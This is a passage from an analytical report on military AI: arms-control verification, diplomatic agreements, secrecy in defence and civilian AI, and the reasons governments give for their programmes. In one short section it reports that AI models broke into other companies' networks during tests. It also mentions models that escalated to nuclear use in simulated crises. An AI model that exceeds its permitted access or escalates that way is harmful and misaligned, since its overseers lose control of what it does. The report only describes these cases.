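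Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. If we leave out a small discount for future payoffs, an agreement without inspections can hold when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ (lambda) is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the rival can react, τ (tau) is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. G is how much better off the cheating side is with the new weapon than if the agreement collapses and it has no new weapon. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The left-hand side is the largest reward for honesty that the rival can offer, multiplied by the chance that a cheating side will lose it. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

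Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 10. The temptation to cheat is then 4. If spies and satellites have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the effort, the left-hand side is 1.9 and the agreement fails. If inspectors raise that chance to 80 per cent, the left-hand side rises to 8.2, which is enough for the agreement to hold. But the inspectors also learn about the other state's bases and weak points, which would help their own side in a war. If that advantage is worth more than 10, their government would gain more by exploiting it than by keeping the agreement, even if it kept all the savings for itself. The other state can foresee this, so it refuses to let the inspectors in.

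Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is slow, so λ is small. That may be wrong for AI, because an army could adapt a civilian model in weeks. If λ is 0.5, the temptation to cheat rises to 24, and the agreement would fail even if cheating were certain to be detected.

The clearest of the historical cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large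 warships, which each side could monitor through espionage.

Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Their work and the dead zone theory support each other but are not independent, because Vaynman is an author of both.

### General-purpose models and the INF Treaty

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applied the idea of distinguishability to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The uses are hard to tell apart at every stage of development:

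- The same chips can run a climate model or a simulation for military planners.
- A model trained to help diagnose patients can also help sort the wounded on a battlefield.
- A company's system for managing deliveries can manage an army's supplies.
- Once the model is in use, its developer's rules may keep armed forces out, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model.

Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, compared this with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched the destruction of banned ones. Sometimes they needed special equipment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the banned SS-20 missile, which looked the same from outside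 as the permitted SS-25. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show what an AI model will do.

Hickey proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which states would test each other's models for dangerous abilities. Anyone can test models that are already public, but military models would be much harder to test because their owners would want to hide the most sensitive results. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that the model they tested was the one in the weapon, since an army could replace the software after they left.

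Hickey therefore thought it more practical to limit weapons that carry AI than to limit the models themselves. That approach would also benefit a company that sells models, but the INF Treaty is evidence for it. The treaty restricted missiles and launchers, which inspectors could see, but not rocket science.

Hickey also judged in 2024 that progress in civilian AI had little effect on military strength, because the models were too unreliable for most military work. This is less true now that the Pentagon has given its staff commercial models through GenAI.mil. As armed forces adopt more civilian AI, their rivals have more reason to worry about each improvement in it.

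### Counting computers instead of models

Large data centres are easier to observe than models. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Both could keep developing AI, but neither could surprise the other with a huge secret project. The agreement would appeal only to states that expect a short lead to be worth little, since a state that expected such a lead to bring a lasting advantage would not want to give warning.

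Even this modest agreement involves a trade-off between transparency and security. Records of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how much computing a country could mobilise in a crisis. AI improves monitoring but can make an agreement harder to reach, because it helps the monitoring state combine those records with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power use. The monitored state must also consider what future AI could extract from old records. It may respond by sharing less, which makes its rival more suspicious and leads it to demand more access.

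A political dispute over how much certainty is enough can also prevent an agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

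Daley proposes monitoring that reveals whether a state complied and as little else as possible, and that lets the monitored state check what the system collected. Cryptography may help, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government. Training is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, because models can now gain abilities by using more computing when they answer a question. Checking compliance with a limit on training would also not reveal whether an army had put an existing model into its drones.

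### AI companies and armed forces

Outsiders also judge a technology by who makes it. Bego argues that closer ties between AI companies and armed forces make other countries trust those companies less. American companies used to present themselves as neutral and global, but some now do so as instruments of American power. Palantir said in a 2026 manifesto that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to take part in national defence, and executives from several large technology companies have joined the US military.

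The United States similarly distrusts Chinese companies because of military-civil fusion, and that distrust helped justify its export controls. It has some basis, since the PLA has used DeepSeek's models in experiments with autonomous drones. But if working for the military is enough to make a company's products suspect, China can distrust OpenAI's and Google's products for the same reason.

China and the United States differ in how freely companies can refuse military work. Under military-civil fusion, Bego notes, China expects private companies to help modernise its military, whereas American companies have mostly chosen military work for money, prestige or patriotism. That difference may not reassure a foreign government. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the United States designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American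 companies are also penalised for refusing.

Bego's best evidence of distrust concerns US allies. In a March 2026 poll, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that the US government could suddenly cut off their access to important technology. A year earlier, Washington had restricted Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images during a dispute over minerals. These cases show that people distrust companies that a government can control, but Bego offers no direct evidence that China enlarged its military AI programme because American companies signed defence contracts.

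### Costly signals

If inspections reveal too much, a state can try to show its intentions in other ways. A speech promising peace is not informative, because a peaceful government and an aggressive one can both give it without losing anything. A gesture is informative only if an aggressive government would lose more by making it than it would gain from being trusted. Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to either kind of government, and that a peaceful one would lose 2 by taking a certain step while an aggressive one would lose 8. Only the peaceful government will take the step, so a rival that sees it can be reassured.

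*Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | A commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Tracking the use of chips in data centres |
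| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover some of the money | Models whose workings people can interpret |

Several of these measures are better signals of competence than of peaceful intentions. An aggressive government would also pay for testing facilities and interpretable models, because reliable weapons are more useful in a war. Promises constrain a government only if others can tell when it breaks them. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is so vague that a rival could hardly prove a violation. Tracking chips is a stronger signal because it would hinder a secret build-up, but it also exposes the most information.

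Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that a state can sometimes reassure a rival without any special gesture. A government that plans aggression while acting friendly has to keep many officials and agencies quiet. Monitoring its staff and restricting what they tell each other hampers its plans. If a government's policymaking is hard to hide and no sign of hostility leaks out, its friendly behaviour is therefore evidence of friendly intentions. Yoder and Spaniel support this with a formal model and illustrate it with Germany's attempts to reassure other powers in July 1914.

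Secrecy about defence AI may make it harder for governments to reassure rivals, a drawback they may overlook. A ministry that already keeps its AI programmes secret can hide an aggressive plan with little extra effort, so a rival learns nothing from its silence. Small teams make this worse, because a project run by a few programmers with a capable model has fewer people who could reveal it than a shipyard does. Rivals are more likely to trust peaceful behaviour from a government that debates its programmes openly, even if it keeps the technical details secret.

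### The diplomatic record

Governments have discussed military AI at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produced a document that was not legally binding. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) shows that support from the two leading AI powers has disappeared.

| Summit | States that endorsed the document | United States | China |
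|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The 2026 figure comes from REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which does not list Russia either. Eighty-five states attended that summit. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), several delegates said tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign.

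An expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the A Coruña document left this out. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained.

The UN has held separate talks on autonomous weapons since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. In their first ten years, the talks produced guiding principles but no binding rules. Hickey points out that the major powers do not even agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

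The United States and China have had more success with each other, but only on narrow points. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

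After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one of the trip's achievements was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Bessent's description would cover both an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds and one who spends an hour checking each target.

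These agreements fit the theory of the dead zone in one respect. They concern how states behave, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend when a technology is too hard to monitor. None limits what AI a state may build or allows inspections. The drawback of agreements about behaviour is that a state usually discovers a violation only after the harm is done.

The theory cannot explain why support for the REAIM documents fell. Signing them required no inspections, and military AI was about as hard to distinguish from civilian AI in 2023 as in 2026. Politics explains the decline better.

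The promise about nuclear weapons is probably the most credible of the American and Chinese commitments. It is as vague and hard to verify as the others, but neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. An incident channel can also be useful without inspections or much trust, because a state whose drone attacks by mistake will want to explain what happened. But Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI systems can fail in ways their operators do not understand, so the state may be unable to show that the attack was an accident or that it won't happen again.

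### The dispute over arms control for AI

In simulated crises, language models acting as national leaders have sometimes escalated without warning, and a few used nuclear weapons. Countries have no way yet to verify that a rival's military AI won't do the same. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that AI researchers should help develop verification tools. They want research on how states could let others inspect parts of a system without revealing the rest, and on whether limits on computing power would make military AI less dangerous. In the meantime, they favour talks and voluntary openness.

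Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing only in military systems, to spare civilian AI. This assumes that inspectors can tell which computers are doing military work, but AI is hard to monitor because that is difficult to tell. Fujimoto and Benz accept that verification may be even harder for AI than for biological weapons, and argue that this makes the risks more urgent. Urgency is a good reason to research verification, though it doesn't make that research more likely to succeed.

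Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of later agreements. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would benefit from any agreement that slowed the leader. They also argue that inspectors could not tell whether a model was being used to write a legal brief or to plan a cyberattack. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this last argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

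Their point about inspections is strong, and Vaynman and Volpe reach much the same conclusion without assuming that China is dishonest. Their claim about Chinese intentions is weaker, because they infer it from China's record on trade agreements and other countries' conduct, and cite no evidence of a Chinese plan to cheat on an AI treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles without trusting each other. Even if China does intend to cheat, Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement is still possible if monitoring is good enough to catch cheating and safe enough to accept.

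Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China and its allies access to advanced chips, software and expertise. They argue that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, citing a suspected scheme to disguise the destination of servers sold through Singapore and attempts by Chinese organisations to access restricted chips through cloud services. These cases also show how hard it is to monitor and enforce export controls, although the United States can tighten its controls without China's consent.

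An international group of scientists began developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments were ready to sign a comprehensive test ban. They worked on this for two decades, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted many of their ideas. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI, but in much shorter cycles, because a method that took 20 years to develop would be designed for chips and models no longer in use.

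## How much of defence AI research is secret, and does the secrecy spread to civilian work?

Rivals that cannot inspect each other's AI, and their citizens, depend heavily on what governments choose to publish. Western governments publish their strategies for military AI and the rough size of many programmes. They reveal much less about how well the systems work or what their contracts with AI companies require. In 2026 secrecy also reached some civilian AI research, though partly because of competition between companies and fear of misuse.

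### What governments publish

The table shows roughly what an outsider can learn about military AI in four places.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Public | Public | Public work programmes | General aims and doctrine |
| Budget | Detailed, with classified lines | Totals, without a full AI figure | Grant for each joint project | One total for all defence |
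| Contracts | Supplier and value, but few of the terms | Supplier and value, but few of the terms | Names of the partners | Some purchase requests |
| Test results | Some audits and summaries | Few | Few | Almost none |
| Incidents | Hearings, audits and press reports | Some accident inquiries | Left to member states | Almost none |

Even the American record has large gaps. Toh and Ayoub (2026) note in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. The Pentagon also keeps its inventories of AI systems secret, though its unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. A 2024 presidential memorandum requires agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI, but they do not have to show the list to Congress or the public.

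Outsiders often learn about failures from audits and hearings. In 2021 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented reality headsets, which use AI to help soldiers understand what is around them. A 2022 audit found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would find the headsets comfortable. At a hearing in 2023, a congressman revealed that most of the soldiers who tried them had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the programme had cost about $1.5 billion. There may soon be fewer test results to publish, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons.

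The Pentagon has also stopped disclosing whether any weapon has needed the senior review that its autonomous weapons policy requires for some systems before development. In 2019 it said that none ever had. In 2023 it would not say whether that was still true, saying it could not comment on individual weapons. An answer would not have named any weapon, though it might have revealed that one existed.

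Britain published a strategy for defence AI in 2022 and has released inquiries into crashes of its Watchkeeper surveillance drone. The European Defence Fund names the companies in each project it pays for. The EU's AI Act requires developers of some high-risk systems to register them and report serious incidents, but it does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. China publishes purchase requests, but they seldom show what resulted.

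*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal from external transparency. Internal transparency means that a military's own operators understand a system, and governments readily promise it because it helps them fight. External transparency means that outsiders can get information about the system or test it, which governments are much more reluctant to allow. Democracies tend to disclose more than authoritarian states, but not always much. Israel, for example, has said little about how its AI targeting systems in Gaza work, and investigative journalists drew attention to them.

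### Three ways to withhold information

Export and publication controls can restrict work that is neither classified nor a trade secret. Under American export rules, an engineer may need a licence to show controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory. The rules generally exempt published research, but a defence contract can require a company to get permission before it publishes anything.

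Commercial confidentiality can keep information from the military as well as from the public. The Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with Silicon Valley, asked its suppliers to fill in worksheets on responsible AI. According to Toh and Ayoub, a 2022 review found that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked.

The type of contract also affects secrecy. Congress created "Other Transaction" agreements in 1989 to attract companies and universities that did not usually work for the military. These agreements free suppliers from many normal rules, including the duty to give the government certified cost and price data. Pentagon spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were of this type.

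### Why officials classify too much

American officials have complained about overclassification for decades. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, traces the complaint to a 1956 Defense Department commission that thought the classification system was "overloaded". Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later said the rule for junior intelligence staff was "stamp, stamp, stamp".

Officials withhold harmless material mainly because they have more to fear from releasing a secret than from withholding too much. Suppose releasing a page would be worth 1 to the public, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a secret whose exposure would do harm worth 500. The expected harm is 0.5, so the public would gain on average from the release. But an official who would be blamed for a leak and get no credit for openness counts the expected harm and not the benefit, and so withholds the page.

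These mistakes can take decades to correct. US rules call for a declassification review after 25 years, so an AI document classified in 2026 may not be reviewed until 2051. Agencies often lack the staff to meet even that deadline, and their workload is growing. The Obama presidential library holds 250 terabytes of digital records, compared with 4 terabytes at the Clinton library.

### What the contracts with AI companies revealed

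The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced the names of the four AI companies and the maximum value of each company's contract. It said they would develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, but gave few details of what the companies had to deliver.

The US news site The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The prototypes' uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts provided for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

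The companies were also due to forecast the risks of future AI models, including their own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, sees this as a conflict of interest and would prefer independent assessments. The public could not debate this in 2025 because it did not know about the clause.

The most disputed document is a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. AI companies train their models to refuse requests they consider dangerous. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), this version called for "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

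The government changed its account of whether the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labelled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not final and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

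The document is good evidence that someone at the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but it does not prove that OpenAI agreed to supply one. The final text would show whether it did. A later contract, signed on 27 February 2026, allowed the military to use OpenAI's models on classified networks. It has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, but the government blacked out everything under that heading. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent contracts with the other companies.

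Some of the redactions probably protect real military secrets, such as the tasks the models perform. It is harder to see what secret a clause about refusal rates would reveal, because a rival that knew the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals could not use this to copy or defeat the model.

404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* describes a more extreme case, in which the Air Force Research Laboratory paid a company more than $100,000 for work on generative AI, then answered a records request with many fully redacted pages. Outsiders cannot tell whether the redactions hide a military capability, the company's methods or wasteful spending.

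### Would AI release more secrets or fewer?

On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for classifying information. The trial will start on a small scale within six months and use an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

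In the memo, Feinberg blames the existing procedures for wrong classifications, trapped data and late releases that erode public trust. The Air Force has separately described frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, which would take one person about 1,600 years to check at 400 pages every working day.

AI could help with a backlog of that size. Klein reports that the State Department trained models on past decisions by human reviewers and has used them to review more than 450,000 diplomatic cables. But models trained this way may also learn to overclassify. Even if the software could show that a page was almost certainly harmless, an official who gets no credit for openness would have little reason to release it.

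Errors could also make the Pentagon more cautious. If ACME wrongly cleared one page in 10,000, it would expose 14,000 sensitive pages from the backlog. Josh Wallin of CNAS told DefenseScoop that most information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But Wallin warned that AI could make mistakes faster, and that a rival could combine many harmless documents to work out a secret.

Klein argues that rivals' language models, which are good at guessing missing words, could learn from stolen American documents how to guess what lies behind a redaction. A blacked-out passage also shows roughly how long the missing text is. Canadian review bodies avoid revealing the length by replacing the text with a short description in square brackets. Klein also considers releasing summaries or releasing less, but thinks that a large cut in openness would damage public trust too much.

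ACME will probably do more to speed up the release of old documents than to open up current AI programmes. Much of Feinberg's aim is to move information faster within the military and between allies, which would not make it public. For new programmes, the result will depend mainly on how strict a standard officials set for the system.

### Secret safety measures for civilian models

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during tests. The companies wanted to keep their federal contracts. Lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

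The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing AI models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but does not name the models.

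Criminals could use the exact method that makes a model misbehave, which is a good safety reason to hide it. That reason does not apply to the names of the companies in the programme, which would help neither criminals nor China. Keeping quiet about a rejected model also prevents other developers from learning from its faults. A company might welcome this silence, as customers may not trust a developer whose product the government has held back.

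### The request to pause cryptography research

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the government, and the discoveries stayed secret for months. In December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

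The NSA disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause, Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and had restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

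The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts this kind of caution but objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

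Whether Goldwasser is right about a pause depends on how far behind Chinese laboratories are. If they have models that can find the same weaknesses, a pause in the United States mainly delays the people who would fix those weaknesses. If they are well behind, theft may be their quickest way to catch up, and a pause leaves them less to steal.

Anthropic has published some of its cryptography research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company published further findings on 30 November, months into its private talks with the government. Anthropic therefore seems to decide what to publish mostly by how much harm publication could do, as cryptographers usually do with newly discovered flaws. A request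 to stop looking for flaws would go well beyond that custom.

### Is defence work the cause?

Much of the secrecy in civilian AI began without any defence contract. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI's rules still banned military use of its models at the time. There is no good public evidence that an AI company has since withheld civilian research because of a Pentagon contract, though a secret restriction would be hard to discover.

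One way to separate the causes is to ask what would make the secrecy end.

| Cause of secrecy | When it should end | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Military rivalry | When the rival has the technology or can no longer use it | A method for finding missile launchers |
| Commerce | When competitors have caught up | The training method of an old model |
| Risk of misuse | When defenders have fixed the flaw | An attack on encryption |
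| Habit | When someone checks and finds nothing sensitive | A routine document with a secret stamp |

The cryptography case will help show why companies withhold their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to encryption without these weaknesses by the first half of 2027, and the rest of the internet will probably take longer. If the companies publish their methods once most users are safe, they probably withheld them mainly for fear of misuse. Rivalry or habit becomes a better explanation if the methods stay secret long after that.

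The risk of misuse explains most of what the companies have withheld so far, because criminals could exploit a flaw in encryption even if the United States had no military rivals. Rivalry better explains the reported request for a pause, given the fear of Chinese theft. The NSA may also have had a motive to keep the weaknesses secret for its own use, since it breaks foreign codes. But it publicly urged a faster move to stronger encryption, which would make those weaknesses less useful for spying.

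The evidence that rivalry spreads secrecy to civilian AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that defence research does. The companies made the cryptography findings while testing their own unreleased models. The government took an interest partly because China might steal and use them.

### The case for keeping more secret

Defenders of secrecy argue that openness gives rivals an unearned advantage. Marijan, who generally favours transparency, accepts that too much detail about a military system could show an enemy how to corrupt its data or interfere with it. That risk is a strong reason to protect technical details, but a weak one for hiding a programme's cost, its purpose or a failed test.

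Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that China can copy part of the Pentagon's advantage without breaking into military computers, because the Pentagon now builds on commercial models. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. The developer needs only those answers, which anyone with an account can collect. Elbaum notes that on one leaderboard the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent.

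Distillation is a problem for the United States, but these figures do not show how large it is. Chinese laboratories also do original research, which would narrow the gap without any copying. Elbaum also cites a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers spent $600 to produce a capable model, compared with the $82,000 it took to train a Meta model. But the researchers started from that finished Meta model, so the $600 paid only for the last step.

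Classifying more defence research would not stop distillation, because the rival is copying a civilian product. Elbaum instead proposes that the Pentagon place liaison officers inside AI companies. When they saw an important new capability, the military would get exclusive access to the model for a time before its public release. This would give the armed forces a head start, though rivals could begin copying the model once it was released. Independent researchers would also have to wait to test it. If a company agreed to delay a model it was otherwise ready to release, defence work would directly cause secrecy in civilian AI.

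## How do governments justify defence AI programmes, and do the reasons hold up?

Governments are more willing to say why they want military AI than how well it works. They usually give one or more of these reasons:

- A rival is ahead or will not wait.
- A technological lead deters war.
- AI makes force more precise and protects soldiers.
- Military research helps the economy.
- Democracies should set the standards for military AI before others do.

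Each reason contains a testable factual claim, but officials seldom supply evidence for it and sometimes treat it as too obvious to need any.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders a memo called *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it, the Department of War (2026) sets a goal of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and six months to show a first result.

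| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations of war against rivals that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Faster development of weapons from technical intelligence, "in hours not years" |
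| Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for 3 million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Most of the other orders are meant to remove delays. The newest commercial models must reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers cannot forbid uses that the law allows.

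Hegseth's memo calls military AI a race four times and an "AI arms race" once, in a paragraph about making software components easy to replace. It doesn't argue for either description, name a rival country or compare programmes. The memo says that the US military already leads and that innovation by American companies fuels the race.

Hegseth relies on this assumption when he tells staff that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Whether that is true depends on how close rivals are and how much harm an unreliable system could do. He estimates neither in the memo, though an internal order is not the usual place for a long argument, and the classified annex may contain more. If the United States really is ahead, it has more time for testing than a country that is behind.

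### Securitisation

In the 1990s the political scientists Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed a theory of securitisation, Wæver's term for how issues leave ordinary politics. Someone with authority says that an issue threatens the survival of something people value, such as their country. If the audience accepts this, the authority can take measures that people would normally resist. The threat can be real, and British leaders were right to treat a German invasion as an emergency in 1940. But once people accept that there is an emergency, they stop asking the usual questions about cost and alternatives.

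The Department of War's strategy is a clear attempt at securitisation. Hegseth tells staff to approach trade-offs about risk "as if we were at war", and lists testing, certification and contracting rules among the "blockers" to eliminate. Holding back a system that failed a test is part of an official's job in peacetime, but under the strategy, an official who does so may count as a blocker.

The attempt has only partly succeeded. Hegseth's subordinates must follow his orders, but Congress does not have to, and his new board cannot waive laws. Congress has also not approved most of the extra money the Pentagon requested for AI and drones in 2027, which suggests that many legislators do not see an emergency that justifies it.

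### A rival is ahead, or will not wait

A government needs different evidence to show that a rival is ahead than to show that the rival will not wait. The first claim requires a fair comparison of what the two sides can do, and the second requires evidence of what the rival would do if the government slowed its own programme.

American officials have cited both being behind and being ahead as reasons to hurry. In 2018 an Air Force general warned that China might soon leave the United States at a major disadvantage. In 2026 Hegseth wrote that the United States was ahead and had to go faster to stay there. Both may have been right at the time. But if being behind and being ahead both lead to the same policy, the comparison with the rival does not determine that policy.

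China gives similar reasons. Chinese military specialists have urged their country to catch up with the United States, and the State Council's 2017 plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition. According to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, the plan also makes "deep integration" of AI with the economy, society and national defence a primary objective. President Putin has presented Russia's effort as a defence against someone else's dominance. When he said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, he added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came first.

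There is good evidence that China has a serious programme. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the US government's 2026 threat assessment describes a national strategy to make China the most influential AI power by 2030. China itself published the same deadline in 2017. This does not show that China would keep up the same pace if the United States slowed down. China would probably continue for its own reasons, though perhaps with less urgency.

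### The $70 billion figure

VeraLinn Jamieson, the general who gave the 2018 warning, was the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence. On 26 July, she estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, which implied growth of about 80 per cent a year. "Go compare what we're spending to what China is spending," she said, as Pawlyk reported in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

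The Next Web (2018) repeated the number within days, next to a figure of "a couple billion" for the United States. A year later, an opinion article in the Washington newspaper The Hill compared the first number with the $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in 2020. MIT Technology Review later wrote that that number had helped spread fear in Washington that the United States was losing an AI arms race.

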